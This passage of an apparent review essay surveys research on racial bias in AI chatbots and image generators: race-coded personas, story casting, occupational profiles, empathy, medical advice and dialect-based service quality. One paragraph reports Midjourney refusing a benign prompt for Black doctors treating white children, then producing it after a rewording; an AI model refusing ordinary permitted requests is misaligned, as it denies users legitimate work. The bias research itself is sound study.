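Goffney herself is delighted, according to Skinner's Newsweek interview with her, *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*. She got the part through an audition, finds the videos "very hilarious" and would consider similar work. She likes that Emma pushes back against rude remarks, and she compared talking to it with looking in a mirror that doesn't copy her movements. She also wants people to understand that she is completely separate from the avatar.

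One version of the complaint does not apply here, because Goffney consented to the use of her face and the gestures that people recognise as a Black woman's did come from one. Digital blackface is therefore a better description of Liv, which had no performer behind it. Goffney's pleasure is also some evidence against the idea that the videos degrade the woman they seem to show, although she is an actress whose career has gained from them.

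Goffney could license her own likeness, but she could not consent on behalf of other Black women to the effects of its use. Nancy Green agreed to play Aunt Jemima, too, and few people now think that her agreement made the character harmless. Goffney also has less control than an actress usually has, because a model writes Emma's replies during the conversation. She insists that she and Emma are separate, which protects her from blame for those replies but means that she cannot vouch for them.

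To argue that Emma is a racialised servant, critics most need to show that Emma is servile, and Nuance Labs says it tried to leave servility out. The planned jobs still matter, because an avatar that argues with strangers in a demonstration may behave quite differently once a shop has told it to keep customers happy.

### Submissiveness in race-coded personas

In September 2026 Wang and colleagues published an audit that tested whether a model changes its behaviour when somebody tells it that it is Black or Asian. Liv and Emma don't show this. The audit used race-coded personas, whose instructions or profile state their race.

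The researchers told three models to answer as a person of a given race, gender, income and age, without mentioning stereotypes. They combined five races, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands into 300 personas. Each persona completed two questionnaires three times on each model, for a total of 5,400 completed questionnaires. One questionnaire was a standard psychological measure of aggression, and the other was the Submissive Behaviour Scale, which has sixteen items such as "I do what is expected of me even when I don't want to". Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5, so totals range from 16 to 80.

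All three models made Asian men more submissive than white men of the same age and income. The gap was 5.9 points in OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 11.8 in Ministral-14B and 5.0 in Qwen 3.5-9B. Averaged over the sixteen items, the two smaller gaps are about a third of a step per item and the largest is nearly three-quarters.

These figures compare men with men. The study also estimated how far each racial gap changes for women, and adding that adjustment gives the gaps between women:

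| Points more submissive than the white persona of the same gender | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | +5.9 | +3.8 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Ministral-14B | +11.8 | +10.2 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | +5.0 | +4.9 | −0.2 | −2.1 |

Wang and colleagues did not test the women's totals for significance, so the smaller ones may be noise. Still, if the models reproduced the mammy stereotype, they would make Black women more deferential than white women, and two of the three did the opposite. By the same sum, Black women score higher than white women on aggression by about 6 points in GPT-5-nano, 10 in Qwen and 20 in Ministral, on a scale from 29 to 145. That looks much more like the stereotype of the hostile Black woman. Wang and colleagues say that their submissiveness results run contrary to that stereotype, but they rely on the coefficients for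 Black men.

Results for aggression varied more across the three models. In Ministral, Indigenous men scored 32.5 points above white men, Hispanic men 24.6 above and Black men 21.3 above. The order was the same in Qwen, with gaps of 8 to 10 points. GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference between white men and any of these groups, but its Asian men scored 10.3 points below white men. Much of the size of Ministral's gaps comes from its white personas, which scored unusually low, averaging 76 points against about 95 in the other two models.

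Poverty affected the answers nearly as much as being Asian did. Low-income personas scored 4.2, 8.8 and 4.4 points higher on submissiveness than middle-income ones, and also scored higher on aggression. Wang and colleagues think this combination reflects low social status in general. If they are right, an instruction to play a poorly paid care aide might produce a more submissive character even without mentioning race.

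However, the scale measures submissiveness, which is different from caring. A good nurse may argue with a patient who wants to stop taking his tablets, and a frightened clerk may give way to people he doesn't care about. Because the scale doesn't measure warmth, patience or devotion, the audit is evidence about whether models make some races servile, not about whether they make them carers. All three models are also small and well behind the best available in late 2026, and it remains unclear whether questionnaires written for people suit models at all.

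### What companion users wanted

Wang and colleagues also interviewed twelve Americans who used chatbots as companions. Each participant chose a race and gender for a companion and talked to two versions of it without knowing how they differed. The researchers had instructed one version to act out its race and bring it up naturally. They had told the other version that it had no race and should never imply one.

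Only one participant preferred the version that acted out its race. When it began an answer with "Growing up as an Asian woman", participants found the remark forced or disorienting. Some thought the version with no race was better at playing the race they had chosen. They seem to have attributed that race to it themselves, much as participants in Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's experiments did with machines that had no face.

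Yet most of them had picked companions of their own race, and some gave reasons to do with care. One Asian man said that after a bad day he would want an Asian father to comfort him. This is also racialised care, but he is asking for it from someone of his own race and isn't treating anyone as inferior. A sample of twelve people is too small to show how common such wishes are, and the opening questions, which the researchers adapted from the two questionnaires, pushed the conversations towards stereotypes. Still, the interviews suggest that people can want a companion of a particular race but dislike hearing it announce its race.

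### Speaking African American English

Dialect can signal race in every sentence, and two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether Black Americans want a chatbot to use African American English. *Not like us, hunty*, by Basoah and colleagues, studied models designed to use African American English or queer slang. Speakers of African American English preferred a model that used standard American English, according to Wang and colleagues' summary, and participants from both groups called the specialised models "unnatural" and "a mockery".

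Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked Black Americans to rate language models' use of African American English. They gave three models the opening of a real interview or social media post by a Black speaker, along with a few examples of the dialect, and asked for a continuation. Some 228 raters judged the continuations and the real speakers' words without knowing which were which. On a scale from −2 to +2 for sounding like something a Black American would say, GPT-4o-mini's interview text scored 1.01 and the real speakers' words scored 0.39. Raters mostly disagreed that the generated text mocked anyone.

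Llama 3's social media posts were the exception, as raters leaned slightly towards calling them mocking (0.14, compared with −0.79 for the human posts). The high authenticity scores may also partly reflect exaggeration. Raters found far more features of the dialect in GPT-4o-mini's interview text than in the real interviews, and Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers could find this excessive.

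Sandoval and colleagues' raters judged whether a passage sounded right as the words of a Black person who had already started speaking, while Basoah and colleagues' participants judged a model that used the dialect as its own. A sentence that is convincing in a transcript can be insulting when it comes from a bank's help desk. Sandoval and colleagues also asked raters whether they would be offended if a chatbot said the text, and on average they mostly said no. But they were imagining a chatbot while reading a single passage, which is less irritating than using one.

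Sandoval and colleagues also asked 104 Black Americans which dialect they would want in seven situations, and got results similar to those of Basoah and colleagues. For a customer-service chatbot, 43 people wanted mainstream American English every time and 12 wanted African American English every time. For a household assistant, the numbers were 27 and 20, while 32 chose the most popular answer, an option to switch. Most people in the survey therefore did not want a chatbot to adopt African American English unasked, even though other Black Americans found a chatbot's version of it convincing. Researchers could test how much the speaker matters by showing two groups identical sentences, attributed to a person in one group and to a chatbot in the other.

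Black Americans have long faced discrimination over their speech at work and at school, and Sandoval and colleagues note that this has made many of them cautious about using the dialect outside personal life. The preference for mainstream English in formal settings formed under these conditions, so although it is a real preference, it is poor evidence that people regard mainstream English as neutral.

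### Carers made for Black users

Youper, an American mental-health company, built a chatbot called "Black Female Therapist" for use inside ChatGPT and described it as a "caring therapist" for the needs of Black people. In Refinery29's *I Spoke To Chat GPT's "Black Female Therapist"*, a Black British journalist describes using it for three days. When she told it she was tired of appearing strong, it replied that her exhaustion was valid, linked the exhaustion to constant worry and systemic barriers, and helped her write a daily mantra. She found it more useful than she had expected, but kept feeling that ChatGPT was mimicking a Black woman.

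The Black psychotherapist Keeley Taverner said such a chatbot might get some people started with therapy, but she doubted that it could grasp the differences among Black lives. A designer who knew Black history only from the United States might never have heard of the Windrush, the ship associated with post-war Caribbean migration to Britain. Taverner also said that a therapist without the right background may mistake loud speech for a symptom of schizophrenia, or religious faith for a defence mechanism. Youper's founder, the psychiatrist Jose Hamilton, replied that a diverse team of engineers, clinicians and cultural experts had worked on the design and training.

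Taverner's point about Britain seems right, and it applies to any product that treats "Black" as a single culture. But she admits that her private clients are mostly middle class, so for many people the alternative to the chatbot may be no therapist at all. The journalist tried the chatbot for three days but didn't take the same troubles to ordinary ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether the persona helped. Ordinary ChatGPT might well have told her that her exhaustion was valid too.

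Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) tested a breast-screening chatbot with and without a persona in *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*. They worked with Cierra Sisters, a support organisation for Black women with breast cancer, on the chatbot, which was meant to encourage women to book mammograms. Its persona was a Black woman called Ebony, and the team scripted every line because they feared that a language model would introduce errors and bias. Between August and December 2022, they showed animated clips of the chatbot to 494 Black women aged 40 to 74. In four versions, Ebony was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and either direct or polite. A fifth version gave the same facts with no name, face or first-person speech.

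The persona made little difference. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged from about 3.5 for the plain version to 3.7 for the polite doctor. Across all five versions, there were no statistically significant differences in trust or in women's stated intention to use the chatbot. The polite doctor did better than the plain version when the researchers compared only those two, but this was one of several comparisons and could easily be due to chance. The survivor, whom the team had designed to seem most like the women themselves, did no better than the plain version on intention to use.

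No version had a white persona, so even a clear result would not have shown that Ebony's race was responsible. A name, a picture and a friendly tone might have raised trust whatever the doctor's race. The women also watched a clip instead of having a conversation, and the researchers measured their intentions, not whether they booked a mammogram.

The women's comments are more informative. Many were pleased, and one wrote, "Finally someone with melanin features." Others thought the persona was a stereotype. One was uncomfortable with the name "Dr. Ebony" and suggested Melissa or Joan, and another pointed out that not all women of colour have natural hair and big hooped earrings. The founder of Cierra Sisters had chosen the picture, and a participant in an earlier focus group had suggested the name. Involving the right people, as Jalloh wants, may therefore make a persona more legitimate without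 making it acceptable to everyone it is supposed to represent.

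## Whom do chatbots cast as helper and helped?

A chatbot asked for a story about a doctor and a patient has to invent both characters. Even if the request doesn't mention race, the characters' names, home towns and family troubles usually suggest their race. The claim about casting concerns these characters.

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, tested the claim on 500,000 short texts from five models: OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2. They collected the texts between August and November 2023, so the results describe models that all four companies have since replaced.

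### Learning, labour and love

Shieh and colleagues wrote fifty everyday scenarios: fifteen about school subjects ("Learning"), fifteen about occupations ("Labor") and twenty about couples, friends or siblings ("Love"). Each scenario had two versions. In the neutral version, for example, a student excels in science or a doctor works an overtime shift. In the other, one character has more power, as when a star student mentors a struggling one or a doctor treats a patient in need. The researchers ran each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times on each model. The prompts called people "American" but never mentioned race, gender or sexuality.

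About 91 per cent of the answers gave characters first names only, so the researchers estimated race from those names. They looked up each name in Florida's voter records, in which 27 million people state their own race. In those records, 88 per cent of people called John are white, so a character called John counted as 0.88 of a white character, and other groups shared the remaining 0.12. The records have no separate category for Middle Eastern or Pacific Islander people, so for these groups the researchers used names from Wikipedia, which is a rougher guide.

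They measured omission with a representation ratio, a group's share of the characters in the neutral stories divided by its share of the American population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. White characters made up 71 to 84 per cent of the total, depending on model and type of story, and their typical ratio ran from 1.25 in school stories to 1.34 in workplace stories. For every other group the typical ratio was between 0.22 and 0.66.

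The measure of subordination compares the two roles in the unequal stories. It divides a group's share of the subordinate characters, such as struggling students and patients, by its share of the dominant ones. Since each story has one character in each role, raw counts can stand in for shares. In the school stories, Juan was the struggling student 2,213 times and the star 12 times, and 2,213 divided by 12 is about 184. For John the sum is 3,005 divided by 5,239, or about 0.6. Shieh and colleagues' counts for some common names in the school stories are:

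| Name | Group most associated with it | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | White | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Maria | Latina | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | Latino | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | Black | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5 |
| Amari | Black | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern | 0 | 0 | 134 | none |

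The five models wrote 75,000 school stories with a mentor and a struggling student. The struggling student was named Maria in about 18 per cent of them, but the name hardly appeared when the prompt didn't include a struggling student.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Juan's ratio depends on only twelve stories in which he was the star, and twelve more would have halved it. The highest ratio in the study, about 1,309 for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories, probably has the same weakness, since a ratio that large requires a very small denominator. Splitting the stories by race, gender, model and type gives a more reliable result. People of colour were subordinate in 104 of the 120 combinations, and white people in 1 of 30.

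The counts also reflect a few stock characters. Amari is the main exception to the pattern, but every Amari who was a star student came from PaLM 2, which used the name repeatedly.

A subordinate character can be the one helping or the one being helped. At school or in hospital the helper is the dominant character, but Shieh and colleagues treat doing someone else's chores in the love stories as subservient. This resembles Roberts's distinction between spiritual and menial housework. The ratios therefore measure a character's rank, which only sometimes shows who is caring for whom.

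### White saviour stories

Shieh and colleagues studied stereotyping, the third harm, by reading stories that contained the most common racially distinctive names. Two of the researchers coded the stereotypes that recurred. Middle Eastern, Asian and Latino characters often appeared as foreigners, and white characters often appeared as saviours.

In one Claude 2.0 story, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has recently moved from Mexico and Spanish is her first language. In another, a social worker called Sara finds food and arranges a payment plan for Jamal, a father of three who has lost his job. He is amazed by her persistence, and she replies, "Helping people is my calling." Across all the workplace stories, Jamal was subordinate 154 times and dominant once. Of the 13 subordinate portrayals that included the word "Inuit", 12 were of sick patients. Native American characters were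 sometimes in charge, but in 18 of 19 such stories they were teaching a friend an old craft, such as making dreamcatchers.

The rescue plot came from the prompts, which asked for one person who helps another. The models added each character's race and the details that went with it. Some of those details may have little to do with race, since a man whose children are hungry would probably be grateful to his social worker whatever his name was. Researchers could check whether John is equally helpless and thankful in the 2,872 workplace stories where he is the subordinate character.

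Shieh and colleagues also don't report how often a white helper was paired with a person of colour. Such pairs must have been common in the school stories, given how many mentors were called Sarah or John and how many struggling characters were called Maria. But the study's evidence for the saviour story is a set of examples, backed by counts of who held each role. The researchers have released all the texts, so someone could count the pairs.

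### Newer models

Later studies have tested parts of this on newer models, but with different prompts. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing a name to complete a sentence consistently favoured names associated with white people. The bias was stronger in a sentence about the next director of ten teams than in one about friends playing with toys. However, race influenced the choice less than gender, age, the name's popularity or even the order in which the names appeared. White names may still be the default, but this result is much milder than Juan's.

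Another result doesn't fit the picture of the helpless Jamal. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o-mini cast 64 per cent of Black people and 48 per cent of Hispanic people as community organisers. An organiser helps others and has some authority, though the role is still narrow and a stereotype of its own.

Findings about gender also depend on the kind of story requested. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write stories about people in 106 occupations, and most of the main characters were women. But UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that six leading models included almost no female characters in children's stories about animals. Because results differ this much between two kinds of story, the ratios from 2023 are a poor guide to what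 a current chatbot would write about a nurse.

### Stories about South Africans

McKenna and Tshuma (2026), two academics who work in South Africa, tested more recent chatbots. In *He’s tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, published in the Daily Maverick, they report giving 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. In the resulting stories, men had plans, ambitions and futures, while women had emotions, relationships and caregiving roles.

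Their full study, *Insidious by Design* (2026), shows that only 96 of the prompts asked for a story, while the other 16 asked about economic development. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the researchers gave each chatbot two story openings to complete with each of twelve names, including the researchers' own. In one, the character gets out of bed, and in the other, the character collects a school-leaving certificate and looks forward to telling the family.

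The stories about characters with Black African names shared a setting and a plot. The characters lived on the edges of cities or in townships, where apartheid had forced people who were not white to live. Money was short, relatives had made sacrifices, and the character hoped for a better life. Mthokozisi Sithole straightens his sheets as his grandmother taught him and keeps a notebook of goals "that sometimes felt impossibly big". Schalk, who has an Afrikaner name, has a bursary to study engineering and a timetable for the coming months. In stories about Black men, the father was often dead or missing. Some of the gender pattern held whatever the family's race. Mothers wept and hugged people, while fathers nodded or stayed in the shed.

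McKenna and Tshuma describe this as racial paternalism. The Black characters are sympathetic, but the stories define them by the obstacles they must overcome, and the white characters by their goals. The pattern is closer to the beginning of a white saviour story, when a deserving person is in difficulty and nobody is coming to help yet, than to a complete one, because no white person needs to appear.

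Two openings and four chatbots make eight stories per name. That is enough to show that a pattern occurs and what it looks like, but too few to estimate well how often it occurs. Even if all eight stories about Mthokozisi had been set in a township, the true rate could be as low as about 63 per cent. Pooling the five Black African names gives forty stories, enough to detect a large difference, but McKenna and Tshuma quote and interpret the stories without counting features. They also knew each character's name as they read, so their expectations could have affected what they noticed.

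Sioux McKenna and Tshuma sometimes compare characters who differ in both race and gender. They contrast Schalk with Nompilo, a Black woman whose story revolves around a text from a former lover, and either could account for the difference. Comparing Schalk with Mthokozisi is fairer, since both are men. The chatbot's answer can also depend on who is asking. ChatGPT gave McKenna a New York flat overlooking Central Park, but when she logged in under her own account, it correctly made her a researcher in Makhanda. McKenna and Tshuma call their findings suggestive, not definitive, which seems right. Their most useful contribution is a list of features, such as missing fathers and dated plans, that a larger study could count.

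### Doctors and children in pictures

Many chatbots now make pictures on request, and a picture shows skin colour directly. In *Reflections before the storm*, a comment in The Lancet Global Health, Alenichev, Kingori and Grietens (2023) described an early test in which they asked the image generator Midjourney for Black African doctors treating white children, the reverse of the familiar charity photograph.

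In a talk covered by the blog post *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, Alenichev later described how Midjourney rejected a prompt for Black African doctors helping "poor and sick white children". A more complex prompt eventually produced the scene, but as he generated further versions, the doctor turned white and the children turned Black. Because Midjourney did produce the requested scene at first, the post goes too far in concluding that the machine cannot imagine a world in which the roles are reversed.

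The refusal and the drift may also have different causes. A refusal usually comes from a safety filter, which could have reacted to a sentence that combined race with suffering children. The drift looks more like a learned association, but image generators of that period often attached a description to the wrong figure, giving one person's hat or hair to another, so some mix-ups would have happened anyway. To distinguish between these two explanations for the drift, researchers could also ask for white doctors treating Black children and count how often the doctors' and children's races are swapped. If swaps are far less common in that direction, misplaced descriptions alone would not explain the drift.

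These experiments are now dated. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on global health images, used Midjourney 5.1, a version from 2023. Some evidence suggests that similar patterns outlast upgrades. The commentary *Generative AI* describes the results of prompting OpenAI's image generator DALL-E in three separate periods. The pictures became more photorealistic, but the same racialised and gendered tropes kept appearing. The commentary relies on close interpretation of the pictures, which can show that a trope survived but not whether it became rarer.

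*How Does AI Represent Social Concepts?* (Wang, Fernandez and Vines, 2025) analysed 140 Midjourney-generated "photos of care". By default, the pictures were stereotyped and left out much everyday care. Better prompts could correct some of this, but writing them took skill and knowledge, so this fix doesn't help a user who just types "a photo of care" and takes the first result. The main finding is about which kinds of care appear, so it does not show that the pictures assign care to a particular race.

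### Do models only mirror the workforce?

A common objection is that models merely reflect the society that produced their training text. South African townships are still predominantly Black, so a story that places Mthokozisi in one is plausible. Shieh and colleagues can only partly answer this objection, because their measure of omission compares characters with the whole population, not with the people who do each job. Real inequalities in schools could also push a subordination ratio above 1, but are very unlikely to push it to 184.

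van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, made the comparison that the objection calls for. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to generate a profile of an American worker in each of 41 occupations, with a name, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. They repeated each request 10,000 times per model, or 1,000 times for DeepSeek, and compared the results with official labour statistics for 2023.

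All four models made nearly every housekeeper in their profiles Hispanic, about 48 percentage points above the real share, which implies that roughly half of real housekeepers are Hispanic. Averaged over all the occupations, the profiles overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12, and underrepresented Black workers by 9 and white workers by 31. Black workers' real share was small to begin with, so the 9-point shortfall nearly removed them from many occupations. In GPT-4's profiles, they appeared mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver.

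Part of the white shortfall probably comes from a difference in how workers are counted. American labour statistics record Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so the same cook can count as both Hispanic and white, whereas the models gave fewer than 1 per cent of their workers more than one label. This difference explains much less of the Black shortfall, since relatively few Hispanic Americans identify as Black.

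The shortage of white workers is also the opposite of what Shieh and colleagues found in 2023. Van der Linden and colleagues tested newer models, but their prompt also required the model to state an ethnicity, whereas a story needs only a name. Training models towards diversity may affect answers that state race outright more than it affects the choice between Sarah and Maria. A study could check this by giving both prompts to the same model.

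A model can exaggerate a group's share of a job without having learned anything false. If about half of housekeepers are Hispanic and a model gives the likeliest answer each time, every housekeeper it describes will be Hispanic. Each profile is plausible on its own, but together they overstate the Hispanic share. This can't explain DeepSeek's librarians, though. Its share of Asian librarians was 82 percentage points too high, so at most 18 per cent of real librarians are Asian, and a model giving the likeliest answer would have chosen another group.

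On gender, the models' stories seem to match people's beliefs about jobs more closely than they match who actually does them. Chen and colleagues ranked their 106 occupations from most male to most female in each model's stories, then compared the order with labour statistics and with a 2003 study in which people rated how male each job seemed. All ten models agreed better with the ratings. The difference was modest, between 0.03 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, and it was smallest for GPT-4o. It still counts against the idea that the models simply reflect the current workforce.

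The models sometimes give disadvantaged groups a better position than they have in society. In the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues could compare, men typically earned $7,592 a year more than women, but three of the four models typically gave both the same salary. Gemini made 85 per cent of software developers women, when the real figure is 20 per cent. It also came close to the workforce's overall racial variety, but in housekeeping, the job closest to domestic service, it made 99.9 per cent of workers Hispanic.

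The results for housekeepers therefore most clearly support the claim that models exaggerate a racialised service role. But that role is associated with Hispanic workers, whereas the mammy stereotype is about Black women. The audit could not test whether models overrepresent Black women as nurses or childcare workers, because the official figures that van der Linden and colleagues used do not break occupations down by race and gender together.

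## Do chatbots give some racial groups worse care?

Chatbots respond to real people in trouble as well as writing stories about fictional ones. Nearly 19 per cent of young people already use them for mental health support, according to *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*. Researchers have looked for worse service to some racial groups in replies to people in distress, in medical advice and in answers to African American English. The differences they report do not all run in the same direction.

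### Empathy in replies to distress

For *Can AI Relate* (2024), Gabriel, Puri and colleagues collected 12,513 posts from 26 Reddit forums, most of them about mental health, and 70,429 replies from other users. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4 write its own replies.

Two licensed clinical psychologists rated replies to 50 of the posts without knowing which ones people had written. They gave GPT-4's replies average scores of 0.86 and 1.11 for warmth and concern, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the human replies 0.23 and 0.50. But the researchers had removed demographic details from these posts, so the ratings don't measure differences by race.

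For the racial comparison, GPT-4 guessed each poster's race from an open statement or a hint, such as a mention of knotless braids. One of the researchers checked 100 of the guesses and agreed with 94. Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort texts into categories, then scored the replies for warmth, understanding of the poster's feelings and interest in exploring them. The comparison covered 253 posters who seemed to be Black, 58 who seemed Asian, 47 who seemed white and 520 whose race GPT-4 could not guess.

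GPT-4's replies to Black posters scored 2 to 13 per cent lower on empathy than its replies to posters of unknown race, according to the study's abstract. The introduction gives the upper figure as 15 per cent, and reports a gap of 5 to 17 per cent for Asian posters. The gap varied with GPT-4's instructions, such as whether to write like a clinician or a forum member.

GPT-4's overall scores were around 0.5 out of 2, so a 13 per cent gap is about 0.065 points. The overall score averages three components, so this gap is equivalent to one reply in five dropping a single step on one component, say from strong warmth to weak. Human replies had a similar gap of 11 per cent, averaging 0.447 for Black posters and 0.503 for white ones. The psychologists found GPT-4 much warmer than the human repliers, so a Black poster might still have got a warmer reply from it than from a stranger on Reddit, which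 would be a reason to use GPT-4 but would not make the difference fair.

It is less clear that race caused the gap. Some of the posts came from forums for Black women, Black men and Black mental health, and they may have differed from the others in subject, length and tone. Gabriel and colleagues therefore ran a counterfactual test, in which they took eleven posts with no hint of the writer's race and added either a statement, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman", or a hint, such as a reference to natural hair. GPT-4's overall scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.55. The lowest score was for posts that described the writer as a Black woman and the highest was for posts that described her as a white woman. That difference would be worrying if a larger test repeated it, but with eleven posts it could easily be chance.

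When Gabriel and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore the poster's race, gender and age, its replies to Black posters still scored significantly lower than its replies to posters of unknown race. When they told it to use that information, no significant racial difference remained. The second instruction did not work for the older GPT-3.5, and with only 47 white posters, a modest gap could have remained in GPT-4's replies without reaching significance.

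OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, and most newer tests of empathy have covered other topics. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) found that four models' empathy varied with an invented user's age, culture and gender, but it did not vary the user's race. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), people rated chatbots' replies in conversations about post-traumatic stress. Participants who were not white gave Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 an average of 3.81 for empathy, against 3.53 from white participants. The difference was not statistically significant, but a classifier's score may still not match how empathetic readers of different races find a reply.

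### Psychiatric and medical advice

More recent tests have looked at medical advice. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical model based on Llama 3, on ten psychiatric cases. Each case had three versions. One left out the patient's race, one implied that the patient was African American, and one said so. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the 120 answers. The diagnoses hardly changed, but the models often proposed inferior treatment when the patient's race was stated or implied. Gemini showed the least bias and NewMes-15 the most. *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* (Lutton, 2025) reports that the bias was greatest in the schizophrenia cases.

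The study collected 120 answers from four models on ten cases, each in three versions, so each model answered each version only once. Running the same prompt twice might have produced some of the differences. No version had a white patient, so the study can't show whether mentioning any race at all would have changed the treatment.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a much larger study by Omar and colleagues. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different social ones, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

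This is unequal care, but it is harder to say which patients got worse care. An urgent referral helps a patient who needs it, but takes time, costs money and carries some risk for one who doesn't. Because the clinical facts were identical, the models must have made the wrong recommendation for some patients, but the direction of the difference does not show whether they overtreated Black patients or undertreated the others.

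The most recent audit found no racial gap. Human clinicians assess pain differently depending on the patient's race and sex, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested whether models do the same. Across six cases, four models with downloadable weights showed no reliable difference, whether the prompt stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name. One apparent pattern came from a single name. The models recommended different doses from one another, so the doctor's choice of model may matter more than the patient's race. Still, six cases could miss a small gap, and the models gave only short, structured answers to prompts that contained no dialect or realistic medical record.

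Earlier results are just as mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found eleven studies of racial or ethnic bias. In one, GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups, which is the sort of undertreatment critics expect. In another, GPT-4's diagnoses were about equally accurate for every group.

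Together, these studies suggest that race affects what models recommend more than what they diagnose. This may be because the symptoms in a case usually point to one diagnosis but leave more room for judgement about treatment. But the pain audit found no gap in treatment, and one study in the review found racially skewed diagnoses in reports by GPT-3.5.

Few of these tests look at race and gender together, although most racialised care roles combine them. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of how models rank emergency patients by urgency, calls this an important gap in the research.

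### Answers to African American English

A user who never mentions race still writes in some dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes a counterfactual test that anyone with access to a chatbot can run. The tester collects realistic user questions, rewrites them in several dialects and compares the quality of the answers.

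The researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with thirty questions that Amazon had published as examples, such as whether a jacket is machine washable. They kept the standard American English versions and used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules recorded by linguists, to rewrite the questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made three sloppier copies of each version, the first in lower case, the second also without punctuation, and the third with typing errors as well. They typed all 720 prompts into Amazon's app by hand and marked each answer for errors and for signs of uncertainty, such as a request for more details.

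Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English. Many of the errors came from one rule of African American English grammar, which allows speakers to leave out "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?" When a question about a particular product left out the verb, Rufus answered wrongly 25 times out of 36, or 69 per cent. When the question included the verb, it answered wrongly 6 times out of 108, or 6 per cent. In the failed cases it searched for other products instead of answering, perhaps because a question without a verb looks like a list of search terms.

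The contrast is large, although all 144 prompts were versions of only six questions. It is also specific enough for an engineer to act on. Harvey and colleagues think training Rufus on common patterns of this kind could dramatically improve its service.

A wrong answer about a jacket does little harm, and a shopper can ask again. The same failure would matter more if somebody asked a health chatbot "This rash contagious?" and got a list of skin creams, but Harvey and colleagues did not test a health service. They say their results show bias against text in African American English, not against Black Americans, because speakers of the dialects did not write the prompts.

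In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT text by native speakers of ten varieties of English and asked other native speakers to judge its replies. The raters assessed 879 exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on nine qualities. On average, they rated GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to the eight non-standard varieties 25 per cent more demeaning, 19 per cent more stereotyping and 15 per cent more condescending than its replies to standard American and British English.

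Raters found replies to seven of the eight varieties more stereotyping than replies to standard English. African American English was the exception, and replies to it were also among the least demeaning. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have worked on this dialect in particular, but they have no evidence that it did. Raters still found these replies more condescending and less natural than replies to standard English. For someone who wants comfort, a condescending reply may be worse than an irrelevant search result.

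Part of the gap may come from the method. Raters judged only replies to their own variety of English, and people from different countries may use a five-point scale differently. The standard English texts were also Reddit posts, while the African American English texts were tweets.

Newer models still have trouble with dialect. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, in which models gave less accurate answers and simpler explanations to questions in African American English than to equivalent ones in standard English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested tended to continue a passage of African American English in standard English.

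These findings differ in how clearly they show worse service. A less accurate answer is worse for anyone. But a reply in standard English may be what the user prefers, since most of the Black Americans whom Sandoval and colleagues surveyed did not want a chatbot to adopt the dialect unasked. A simpler explanation may be clearer or may leave something out. In *Dr. Bias* (2025), models instead gave Indigenous patients medical advice that was more complex and less readable.

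### When the user's race is stated

In one study, ChatGPT responded more kindly when a user said she was Black than when she said she was white. In 2024, Rasheeta Chandler of Emory University and colleagues tested what the free version of ChatGPT told Black women about preventing HIV. According to Wolters Kluwer, which published the study, they used eight prompts in four pairs. In one pair, a college student said that her doctor had mentioned HIV prevention and that she didn't fully understand. ChatGPT's reply was straightforward and neutral when she said she was white, but compassionate when she said she was Black, telling her that her doctor had raised the subject "because they care about your well-being".

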